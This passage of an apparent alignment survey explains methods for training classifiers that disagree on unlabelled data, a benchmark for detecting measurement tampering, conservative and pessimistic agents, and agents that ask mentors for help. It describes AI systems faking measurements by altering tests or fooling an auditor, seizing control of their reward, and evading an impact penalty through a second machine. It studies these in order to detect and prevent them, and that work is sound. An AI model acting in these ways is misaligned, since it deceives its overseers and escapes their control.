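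L_S = (1/N_S) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢ | xᵢ, θⱼ)

Here N_S is the number of labelled examples, xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label and θⱼ denotes the weights of head j. The function ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the head gives to the label. This part is ordinary training, applied to every head.

The second part covers the unlabelled (target) data. A *disagreement group* g is a combination of answers in which at least two heads differ. With two heads, the groups are (0,1) and (1,0). The probability that an example belongs to a group is the product of the probabilities that the heads give to the answers in that group. The user sets a lower bound r(g) on the share of unlabelled examples that belong to each group. If there are N_T of them, ACE selects the

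k(g) = ⌊N_T × r(g)⌋

examples most likely to belong to group g, where the brackets mean rounding down. It sets m(i,g) to 1 for the selected examples and to 0 for the others. The loss is then

L_T = Σ_g [ λ(g) / Σᵢ m(i,g) ] × Σᵢ Σⱼ m(i,g) ℓ(c(j,g) | xᵢ, θⱼ)

where c(j,g) is the answer that group g assigns to head j, and λ(g) is a weight that the user chooses. In effect, ACE makes up labels for the selected examples and gives different heads different labels. After each small adjustment of the weights it makes a new selection. The bound also starts at zero and rises after each pass through the data, so that early mistakes affect few examples.

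### One update on four photos

Suppose two heads have begun to learn the cow and camel task, with label 1 for "cow". There are four unlabelled photos, and the bound on the total share of disagreements is 0.5. Dividing this equally gives each group 0.25, or one photo.

| Photo | Head 1, probability of "cow" | Head 2, probability of "cow" | Probability of (0,1) | Probability of (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
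| 1. Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 2. Cow on sand | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 3. Camel on grass | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 4. Camel on sand | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

For the third photo, the probability of (0,1) is (1 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.42. This is the highest in its column, so ACE selects the third photo for (0,1). It selects the second photo for (1,0), also with probability 0.42. The loss on each selected photo is

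−ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.36 + 0.51 = 0.87

The gradient widens both disagreements. For the camel on grass, it lowers head 1's probability of "cow" from 0.3 and raises head 2's from 0.6. For the cow on sand, it raises head 1's probability from 0.7 and lowers head 2's from 0.4.

A head computes its probability from a score z, as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the slope of the loss with respect to z is the probability minus the made-up label. For the camel on grass, the slope is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for head 1 and 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for head 2. If one step subtracted these slopes from the scores, head 1's probability would fall to about 0.24 and head 2's would rise to about 0.69. The probability of (0,1) would rise from 0.42 to 0.52.

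The first and fourth photos add nothing to L_T. The heads' answers on them may still shift a little, because changing the network's weights affects its output on every photo. If training continues in the same direction, head 1 will call the first two photos cows and head 2 will call the first and third photos cows. Head 1 is then an animal classifier and head 2 a background classifier, even though no one labelled the four photos.

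D-BAT would act differently on the same photos. With head 1 fixed, the slope of its penalty for head 2's score is about 0.49 on the cow on grass and 0.18 on the cow on sand. The penalty therefore pushes head 2 hardest on the cow on grass, where the two concepts agree, and pushes it towards calling that ordinary cow a camel. The labelled photos push head 2 the other way, so the result depends on the weight of the penalty. DivDis has less to correct, because the heads already give different answers with an average probability of 0.4, and independence would require 0.5. The animal and background classifiers would produce exactly 0.5 on these photos.

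### How much disagreement each method needs

The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled examples on which the candidate concepts disagree. In the four photos it was 0.5. It varies widely across real collections, and the person who collects the data usually doesn't know it, since nobody has labelled the examples.

Daniels and colleagues ask when a method gives the true pair of concepts the lowest possible loss. D-BAT does so only when the mix rate is exactly 1. A single photo on which the animal and background classifiers both confidently answer "cow" makes the penalty for the pair infinite.

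DivDis requires the concepts to be independent in the unlabelled data. If half the photos show cows and half show grass, independent concepts disagree on half the photos, which is a mix rate of 0.5. The required rate is lower for rarer concepts. If each of two concepts applied to one photo in ten, it would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

ACE gives the true pair the lowest possible loss whenever the bound for each group is no higher than the group's real share. This requirement is much weaker, but it can still fail to hold. If only one of the four photos had been a real disagreement, ACE would still have selected two and trained one head to give the wrong answer on the other photo.

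A method can meet the requirement and still fail to find the true pair. Ordinary training meets it at every mix rate, since both concepts fit all the labels, but two heads can both learn the background. With a low bound, ACE also gives zero loss to any pair of heads that fits the labels and disagrees confidently on enough new examples, whatever the disagreement is about.

Daniels and colleagues expect ACE to favour natural concepts because its heads disagree confidently. Two heads can satisfy DivDis by answering 0.5 for every new photo, since those answers are also independent. ACE trains the heads towards definite answers, which tends to push the boundary between "cow" and "camel" into regions with few examples. If the boundaries of human concepts lie in the same regions, the heads will learn human concepts. This is plausible for cows and camels, which rarely come in intermediate forms,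 but less so for concepts such as honesty or harm, where borderline cases are common.

### Results on images and text

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, a set of bird pictures in which every training picture shows a waterbird on water or a land bird on land. The test pictures include all four combinations. With two heads, DivDis correctly classified 82.4% of the pictures in its worst combination. Two independently trained networks scored 34.8% together, and 36.0% when the experimenters used a few test labels to pick the better one. DivDis with four labelled test examples also did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

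In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a vehicle. The training images paired every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck, and the intended label was the vehicle. Three existing methods, including ordinary training, did no better than guessing, while DivDis was more than 75% accurate.

D-BAT also did much better than ordinary training when the correlation was complete. On the coloured digits, its better network reached 90.2% accuracy, up from 12.3%. On the digits with vehicles, it reached 73.3% when the unlabelled images showed cars and trucks in new pairings, but only 58.0%, not far above chance, when they showed frogs, cats and other subjects. On tissue slides from cancer patients at an unfamiliar hospital, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1%, but on photos of household and office items it made little difference.

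Daniels and colleagues then compared ACE, D-BAT, DivDis and ordinary training on six datasets with complete spurious correlations. One was a simple arrangement of points on a grid. Two joined digits to pictures of clothes or vehicles. The other three were Waterbirds-CC, a set of celebrity photos in which hair colour matched gender, and a set of sentence pairs in which every contradiction contained a negation. The team varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data from 0.1 to 1.0, ran every configuration with three random seeds, and tried ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. They scored each method by its gain in accuracy over ordinary training, averaged across the intended and spurious concepts.

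| Method | Mix rates at which the true concepts have the lowest loss | Best results | Weak results |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 1 | Its own best was at 1.0 | Worse as the rate fell; low median score throughout |
| DivDis | About 0.5 if both concepts are balanced | Its own best was at 0.5 | Worse in both directions |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 0.1 and above | Beat every other method at 0.1 | Worse as the rate rose |
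| ACE, bound 0.5 | 0.5 and above | Beat every other method at 0.5 and above | Poor below 0.5 |

The results mostly fit the theory. ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat D-BAT and DivDis even at the mix rates that suit those two methods best. ACE with a bound of 0.1 should have been valid throughout, but it got worse as disagreements became more common. One likely reason is that it trains the heads on only a tenth of the unlabelled examples, so the heads may diverge on the wrong tenth or stay alike on the rest.

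Two features of the comparison favour ACE, and Daniels and colleagues disclose both. They chose settings using a measure that suits ACE's loss better than its rivals' losses. They also gave D-BAT's penalty a weight between 0.01 and 0.3, although its developers had found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. On the original Waterbirds pictures, where a few training birds appear against the unusual background, their version of D-BAT classified only 60.2% of birds correctly, with large differences between runs. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported 88.7% for their version. The set-ups were not identical, but the gap suggests that the comparison understates what D-BAT can do.

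On those pictures, ACE with a bound of 0.5 classified 92.8% of the birds correctly and DivDis 91.0%, which is not a clear difference. ACE was better at classifying the backgrounds, with 90.7% correct against 72.9% for DivDis. Recovering this second concept matters when nobody knows in advance which concept the designers will want.

The experimenters matched heads to concepts using the correct test labels, so the scores show whether a good version of each concept was among the candidates, not whether a user would have recognised it.

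A user of ACE must also choose the bound. Daniels and colleagues suggest running the method with many bounds. The loss on held-out data should stay roughly level until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, and then get worse. This signal was very strong on the artificial images and moderately strong on the more realistic ones. But they chose the cut-off for "worse" using the true mix rates and test results, and they call the rule somewhat ad hoc.

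They call the choice of bound one of two fundamental limitations. The other is that heads can disagree because of unrelated features. If all the training photos are bright and some of the new ones are dark, for example, a head could learn "cow, unless the photo is dark". That rule would fit every training label and disagree confidently with the other head, but nobody would want it.

### Detecting tampered measurements

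The most direct test of these methods on an alignment problem uses a benchmark from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). Developers often can't observe the outcome they want, so they train an AI on several indirect measurements of it. For example, they might reward a coding model when a program passes a set of tests. *Measurement tampering* occurs when the AI makes all the measurements look good without achieving the outcome, for instance by altering the tests.

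The benchmark consists of four text datasets. Each has a small *trusted set*, in which the measurements always match the outcome, and a larger *untrusted set*, in which some don't. This models a situation where people understand an AI's simpler actions well enough to rule out tampering, but not its more complicated ones. A case in which all the measurements are good is a *real positive* if the outcome is also good and a *fake positive* if it is bad. A detector has to tell these apart without seeing the true outcomes in the untrusted set. Its score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

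One dataset turns the guarded vault of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" into short computer programs. The vault is a list that at first contains a diamond. Code by a "protector" and then a "robber" changes the list. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the vault includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector's code makes the first and third measurements give the values expected for a diamond, whatever the vault contains. The robber's code then takes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness.

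In another dataset, GPT-4 writes stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target. In some stories the AI plans to make the money, and in others it plans to fool the auditor, for example with a copy of the bank's website. GPT-4 also supplies the measurements by predicting what the auditor would find on the website, by telephone and in the transaction records. GPT-4's judgment of whether the money would really be in the account counts as the true outcome.

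The trusted examples alone can't show which concept a detector should learn. "The diamond is in the vault" and "all three measurements are good" have the same label in every trusted case, so this is another complete spurious correlation.

Roger and colleagues' most successful method uses failed tampering to detect successful tampering. If the shine suggests a diamond and the hardness doesn't, something has probably interfered. They train a probe to separate cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases, and then use it on cases where all the measurements are good. This works if successful and failed tampering look alike inside the model. It doesn't help against a system that never leaves a failed attempt.

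Daniels and colleagues applied ACE and DivDis to the vault programs and the stories, with eight random seeds, using the trusted set as the labelled data and the untrusted set as the unlabelled data. The measurements are almost always good when the outcome is good, so nearly all disagreements are cases where the outcome is bad and the measurements are good. ACE therefore needed only that group, and the intended head is the one that predicts "bad" when the heads differ.

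The probe for failed tampering scored highest on both datasets, with 0.985 on the programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within about 0.01 of the probe on the programs. On the stories, ACE scored well above the simple baselines but below the probe. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but scored lower than ACE, especially on the stories.

ACE achieved this without using the measurements in the untrusted set as labels, so it might still work against an AI that leaves no failed attempts. But the test favoured ACE in some respects. The experimenters set its bound at 0.1, which almost exactly matched the share of fake positives in the untrusted data (about 10%). In practice, a developer would not know how often an AI was tampering. The experimenters also left out the other two datasets, including the one Roger and colleagues consider closest to a problem developers will soon face.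 In that dataset, a detector has to recognise programs that pass all their tests but are wrong, and none of the methods in the original study closed much of the gap between the simple baselines and a detector trained on the true outcomes.

### The effect of the data and the network

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested D-BAT and DivDis two years before the paper on ACE. None of them had helped develop either method, though most worked at EPFL, the Swiss university where D-BAT was developed.

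They found that each method works well only with a particular kind of unlabelled data. On the digit-and-vehicle data, D-BAT did best when the digit and the vehicle always disagreed, and DivDis did best when they disagreed half the time. At other rates of disagreement, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points, and neither changing the penalty weight nor adding classifiers made up for the loss. This result supports the later account of why the mix rate matters, and the researchers who found it had no stake in ACE.

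The choice of network also affects the results. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with various architectures and kinds of pretraining (the general training a network receives before it starts on a particular task). On Waterbirds-CC and the photos of household and office items, the second-best network was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, did not reliably predict which network would do well.

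The right network also depends on the unlabelled data. To show this, the D-BAT paper divides ten kinds of image into two classes and constructs two spurious concepts. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network, tends to learn one of them, and ResNet18, a network designed for images, tends to learn the other. The training set included only images on which both spurious concepts agreed with the true label. D-BAT then trained each network with two different sets of unlabelled images.

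In one set, the true label was always the opposite of the perceptron's favoured concept and unrelated to ResNet18's. D-BAT reached 89.2% with the perceptron and 56.7% with ResNet18. In the other set, the two concepts swapped roles, and D-BAT reached 55.4% with the perceptron and 77.0% with ResNet18. D-BAT's second classifier learns to disagree with the first, so it learns the true label only if the first classifier's concept is the opposite of that label on the new images. The labelled data were the same in all four cases, so a developer could not have used them to tell which network would work.

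Training more classifiers might avoid these problems, since a longer list is more likely to include the intended concept. On a simple task with points in a plane, Lee and colleagues found that 20 classifier heads together covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fitted the labels.

But straight lines are a small family, and a large neural network can represent almost any way of labelling new data. Benoit and colleagues prove that a long list of diverse classifiers can then be useless. Suppose there are four new photos and the true label of each is 1. Consider seven classifiers that give these answers:

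0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001, 0110

Any two of the classifiers agree on at most two of the four photos, so the list is very diverse. Yet none is right about more than two, which is no better than guessing. The classifiers also need a tendency to learn the kind of concept people use, and this has to come from the network and its pretraining.

Their experiments agree with the proof. Starting from the second-best network for each method, they increased the number of classifiers from two to five. On the hardest combination in Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's accuracy stayed at 57.1%, while DivDis's went from 49.4% to 48.4%, with small fluctuations in between. DivDis got worse with more classifiers, up to 64.

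ACE addresses part of this criticism, because a user can adjust its bound to the unlabelled data. Whether ACE is also sensitive to the choice of network is less clear, because Daniels and colleagues used one architecture for all the image collections and another for the sentence pairs, with two heads each time. (Aligned AI has also tried ACE in an agent that plays CoinRun.) Their experiments also don't show what happens when more than two concepts fit the labels, which is likely to be common with goals that people care about.

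## Choosing an action while the goal is ambiguous

An agent with several readings of its goal usually has to act before anyone knows which is right. Sometimes one course of action satisfies all of them, and the "prudent" agent in Aligned AI's *CoinRun* (2023) draws on this idea. Otherwise the agent can ask a person, average the readings, maximise the worst case, keep to familiar cases, or stop. *Conservative behaviour* means taking only actions that are acceptable under all, or nearly all, plausible readings of the goal.

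### Three crates and two readings

Suppose Armstrong's cube-sorting AI can send a customer one of three sealed crates, a small box of palladium cubes a fifth the size of a crate, or nothing. Every cube in its training room contained palladium, so its goal could be "send cubes" (R0) or "send palladium" (R1). Crate A holds only vanadium cubes, and crate C holds only palladium eggs. Crate B holds a mixture in which 60% of the objects are cubes and 60% contain palladium. Under each goal, an option's score is the number of suitable objects sent, as a share of a full crate.

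| Action | R0: cubes | R1: palladium | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vanadium cubes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: mixture | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C: palladium eggs | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Small box of palladium cubes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging weights an action's score under each reading by the reading's probability and picks the action with the highest total. Maximising the worst case picks the action whose lowest score is highest. If the two readings are equally likely, both rules pick B.

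This agreement depends on how the designers measure each reading. If they give each palladium object three points instead of one, R1 still ranks the crates in the same order, but A, B and C now score (1, 0), (0.6, 1.8) and (0, 3). Their averages are 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5, so averaging picks C, while the worst-case rule still picks B.

Adding a constant to every score under one reading leaves that reading's ranking unchanged but can change which action the worst-case rule picks. Suppose the designers return to the original units and add 1 to every score under R1. The crates now score (1, 1), (0.6, 1.6) and (0, 2). The worst-case rule picks A, whose lowest score is 1, while averaging still picks B. A learned reward rarely comes with meaningful units or a meaningful zero, so both rules need some convention for comparing scores across readings.

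The AI could ask the customer which reading is right. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, the AI can then send A or C as appropriate and get 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, compared with 0.6 for B. But the customer might not know. If their answer is right with probability p, following it gives an average of p − 0.1, so asking beats sending B only when p is above 0.7.

Now suppose the customer actually wants objects that are all alike, because their machine jams on a mixture. Everything the AI picked out in training was alike, so this goal fits the training data too. Crates A and C would score 1 and crate B would score 0. Averaging and the worst-case rule both pick crate B, because neither calculation includes the true goal.

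The small box would still score 0.2, since its contents are just like the objects the AI picked in training. Asking "cubes or palladium?" would also lead to a good crate, but only by luck. An open question would be better, because the customer could reply that either is fine as long as the objects match.

### Keeping to the examples

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, whose tank classifier requests clarification about ambiguous pictures, also propose that a system should learn *conservative concepts*. Suppose a system has learned from examples what a screwdriver is and must now make one. The easiest way to satisfy its classifier might be to make an extremely tiny screwdriver, but they would prefer a fairly ordinary one.

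On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a conservative concept as one that is simple and covers as few things as possible. In his example, someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits these answers. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative still. The most conservative category is just a list of the four examples, which would never allow the system to produce anything new.

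A conservative concept only has to lie inside the intended one, which is a much weaker requirement than matching it. If the designers meant "odd numbers", a system that produces only primes between 3 and 19 will be overcautious, but every number it produces will be odd.

A change of ontology can help or hurt. Before the cube-sorting AI's ontology includes metals, even its most conservative concept includes vanadium cubes. Once metals are added, the AI can recheck its training examples, find that they all contained palladium, and exclude the vanadium cubes. But in a very detailed model, every new cube differs from all the training cubes in some way, so a system that excluded every such difference would accept only its training examples. Avoiding this depends on knowing which extensions are natural.

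The concept also covers only the product. An AI could make an ordinary screwdriver by a very harmful method, so it would need a conservative concept of acceptable plans as well.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava and she doesn't think to mention it, but the robot later encounters some.

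The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells on its route. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote and w the weights she really wants. The robot assumes that Alice probably wrote something that works well on her training map:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the list of average feature counts the robot would produce on the training map if it followed w̃, so w · φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be by Alice's true standards. The number β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this formula into a probability for each possible w.

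The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the product w · φ̃ is the same whatever weight w gives to lava. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward. If it started out unsure whether lava was terrible or wonderful, it still is. It then samples weights from its posterior distribution, plans for the worst case among them, and takes a detour around the lava.

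The exact calculation is too slow, because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward function that Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of those reward functions. The other infers a reward as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In the harder version, it saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and none of them stood for lava. The paper measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

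A robot that followed Alice's reward literally often drove into the lava. The robot that used inverse reward design avoided it reliably in the easy version and almost as well when Alice had defined her reward directly on the 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target and so discarded information the robot needed.

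Another test used a complete spurious correlation. Two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but on the test map one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the worst-case rule's choice depends on where the features' zero point is set, which is arbitrary. Suppose the robot has two actions and someone shifts the features so that the second action's features are all zero. That action then scores 0 under every set of weights, so the rule picks it unless the other action is better under all of them. They tried several reference points for zero. If the starting state always scores zero, the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure. The average of the features from training worked best in their tests, probably because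 the test maps resembled the training map.

The robot can also take the worst case over a whole route or separately at each step. The stepwise version is more cautious, because different steps can use different weights, and it worked much better. The robot had only a sample of possible weights, and the whole-route version needs a single set in that sample to give pessimistic values to every kind of terrain at once. The sample may not include such a set. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. Low variance alone would be a poor guide, since an action that is certain to be terrible has no variance.

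Inverse reward design needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the hypotheses. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method by having the robot ask the designer to choose between candidate rewards, but it still needs a prior over the true reward.

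A change of ontology replaces the features, so the old weights no longer apply, but the method suggests a remedy. The robot learns from Alice's reward that a certain behaviour was good on the training map. If it kept a detailed enough record of that map, it could describe the same behaviour in its new features and repeat the inference. This resembles Armstrong's advice to compare each new model with the original training environment. The remedy fails if the record leaves out something the new features describe, such as the metal in the cubes.

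### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Inverse reward design lets the agent be uncertain about its reward but assumes that it knows how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is uncertain about its whole world model, including how the model predicts rewards. The agent starts with a countable list of world models, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as it makes observations.

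The agent ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that policy. With a higher β, the agent considers more models and is therefore more pessimistic.

An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor who can act in its place. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were correct. If that exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

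Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove a safety result. Let E be some event that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c is the prior probability of a "doomsday" copy divided by w. The copy makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever.

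The proof depends on this copy. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so their relative probabilities don't change. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the copy into account, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent must therefore choose another action or defer to the mentor. This approach has a big advantage over a list of forbidden outcomes because nobody has to define E or recognise it as harmful.

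However, the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could first watch the mentor for a long time, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent started acting.

The guarantee also covers only the final step towards E, so the agent can lead the mentor close to an unprecedented event without causing it. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward. The agent learns to choose heads more often. Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% certain that the choices aren't from a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter show that E is certain to happen, whatever the value of β. Together with the safety result, this implies that when β is very close to 1, the mentor usually makes the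 choice that causes E.

The theorem assumes that the true world model is on the agent's list of models and that the mentor's policy is on a similar list. An idealised agent's list can include every computable model, so no discovery in physics can require a model that isn't on it. But such an agent is impossible to run, and a practical version would need a much shorter list. If the true model isn't on the shorter list, its doomsday copy isn't either, and the proof no longer applies.

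The word "unprecedented" is also a problem, because reaching any new date is unprecedented. If β is high enough for the agent to consider a model in which all reward stops on a given date, it will have to defer to the mentor when that date arrives. The agent dismisses that model once rewards continue, but there are endlessly many others. A given β protects best against events that are simple to describe in the language underlying the agent's prior, and these may not be the events people care about.

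Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward at a keyboard. The agent might have one plausible world model in which reward is whatever number someone types, and another in which it is how satisfied the operators are. A pessimistic agent that considered both would leave the keyboard alone, because stealing it scores badly in the second model. This works only if the agent finds the second model, which is the intended one, likely enough to consider, and Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled whether it would.

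Armstrong expresses a similar hope in an AXRP interview. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the goal "make videos like these" fits the data best, but he strongly believes that "make actual people happy" fits almost as well, though he says he hasn't proved it.

### What a guarantee for asking requires

An agent that asks for help must know when it can stop asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm), but the agent never sees these probabilities. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the probabilities for the actions it takes. The agent should bring this chance close to the mentor's while asking for help less and less often.

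They assume that advice carries over between similar situations, and call this *local generalisation*. If the mentor recommended an action in situation x′, using it in situation x instead of the mentor's own choice for x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. This rules out situations that look almost the same but in which the mentor's advice for one would be disastrous in the other.

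Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent faces a million situations but asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent will make about 450,000 wrong guesses. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been completely safe.

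The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It keeps a weight for each policy in the class, questions the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that mispredicted the mentor's answer. When a policy suggests an action, the agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Learning the policy keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake.

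In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent acts in an environment that is never reset and where some mistakes are permanent. An untried action might lead to permanently high or permanently low reward, so the agent can't safely ignore it or try it. The researchers prove that if the agent can ask a mentor for help, the average gap between its reward and the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks. They believe this may be the first such formal proof for an agent in an unknown and unbounded environment.

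These results concern the very long run, and their practical value depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With n numbers, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. A realistic description of a hospital or a road would need far more than ten numbers. The bound covers the worst case, so a real agent might need fewer questions.

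Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one doesn't need the true model of the environment among its hypotheses, but it needs the mentor's true policy to be in the class, and it needs a reliable measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a suitable description has to treat them as very different. The agent doesn't have to construct this description, but it must be able to tell how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about.

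If the relevant feature is missing from the agent's model, both assumptions fail. An AI that doesn't know about metals can't distinguish a vanadium cube from a palladium cube, so it will compute a distance of zero between them and treat the vanadium cube as familiar. A mentor who can see the metal may give different advice about the two cubes, and no policy based on the AI's own description could reproduce that advice. The CoinRun agent probably had this problem, since Trinh and colleagues found signs that its internal representation left out the coin.

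Researchers are also testing learned rules for when to ask. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark with simulated experts in a range of environments. The agent trains without contact with the experts, then must decide in new conditions when to act alone and when to accept a penalty for asking for help. The benchmark is closer to real use than the theorems are, but a good score on it is not a guarantee.

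### When safety concepts splinter

Armstrong argues that model splintering affects almost every approach to AI safety, because the concepts meant to keep an AI safe can also lose their meaning. One of his examples is *attainable utility preservation*, a method by Alexander Turner and colleagues for limiting an agent's impact. Roughly, it penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. In ordinary situations, a large change usually means the agent has gained power or caused side effects, so the penalty discourages both.

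In unusual situations, an action can have a low penalty but a high impact. For example, an agent might build a second machine and give it great power while keeping its own measured abilities the same. The formula would still produce a low penalty. This failure is more dangerous than that of De Blanc's temperature goal, which became impossible to calculate, because nothing alerts the agent or its designers that the penalty has lost its meaning.

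"Harm" can splinter in much the same way. An agent with a rule against physically injuring people may need to decide whether the rule covers a conversation that strengthens a delusion. Even "stop" has a clear meaning only for simple machines. If an AI has started other programs or made promises on someone's behalf, stopping could mean ending its own process, ending everything it started, or leaving things in a safe state.

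Designers could apply the earlier methods to the safety concepts themselves. An agent could keep several readings of "low impact" and take only actions that are low-impact under all of them. This should help with the second machine, since one obvious alternative reading would count the power of everything the agent builds. But the agent needs a way to produce those readings and to notice when they are all wrong, so it faces the same difficulties with a new concept.

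This problem is probably less serious than it sounds for limited systems. A delivery robot can stop at the kerb without a general theory of stopping, and its designers can check most of the situations it will meet. The problem matters more for a system that finds strategies nobody anticipated, because measures of impact have the least evidence behind them in those cases.

### The cost of caution

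Respecting more readings of its goal makes an agent safer but leaves it fewer actions to choose from. If each reading independently ruled out a random tenth of the available actions, 20 readings would leave about 12% and 50 would leave about 0.5%. Real readings overlap in what they rule out, so the loss would be smaller, but methods for producing rival readings can generate a very large number, and an agent that respected all of them might never act. Armstrong says in his AXRP interview that it is easy to construct cases with so many options and such serious consequences that concept extrapolation can't solve them.

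Caution also makes an agent miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect to fix this by asking the designer further questions.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If no crate is sent, the customer misses a delivery, but a robot that stops halfway through an operation could kill the patient. The worst-case rule can handle this only if stopping has its own score under each reading, not if the designers have set that score to zero for convenience, as they do when they use the starting state as the reference point.

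Conservative concepts are particularly risky for moral goals. Armstrong gives the example of extending "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he considers a success although it went far beyond what the writers intended. A system that kept to the cases its authors had in mind would not have made this extension. But a system willing to go beyond those cases could also have extended the idea in a much worse way.

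Asking people is the best way out of these difficulties when they know the answer. However, Plaut and colleagues measure success in their guarantees against the mentor's own performance, so an agent that perfectly copies a reckless mentor fully meets the standard. They therefore recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

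It should often be safer for an agent to ask people what they would do than to ask them to approve a complicated plan. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor watching an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have stumbled into that sequence alone. But asking what people would do limits the agent to actions they can think of, which gives up much of the benefit of a more capable system. It also doesn't help with questions like the moral status of chimpanzees, where a mentor can choose an action without knowing whether it is right.

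## Testing whether an agent's goal followed its referent

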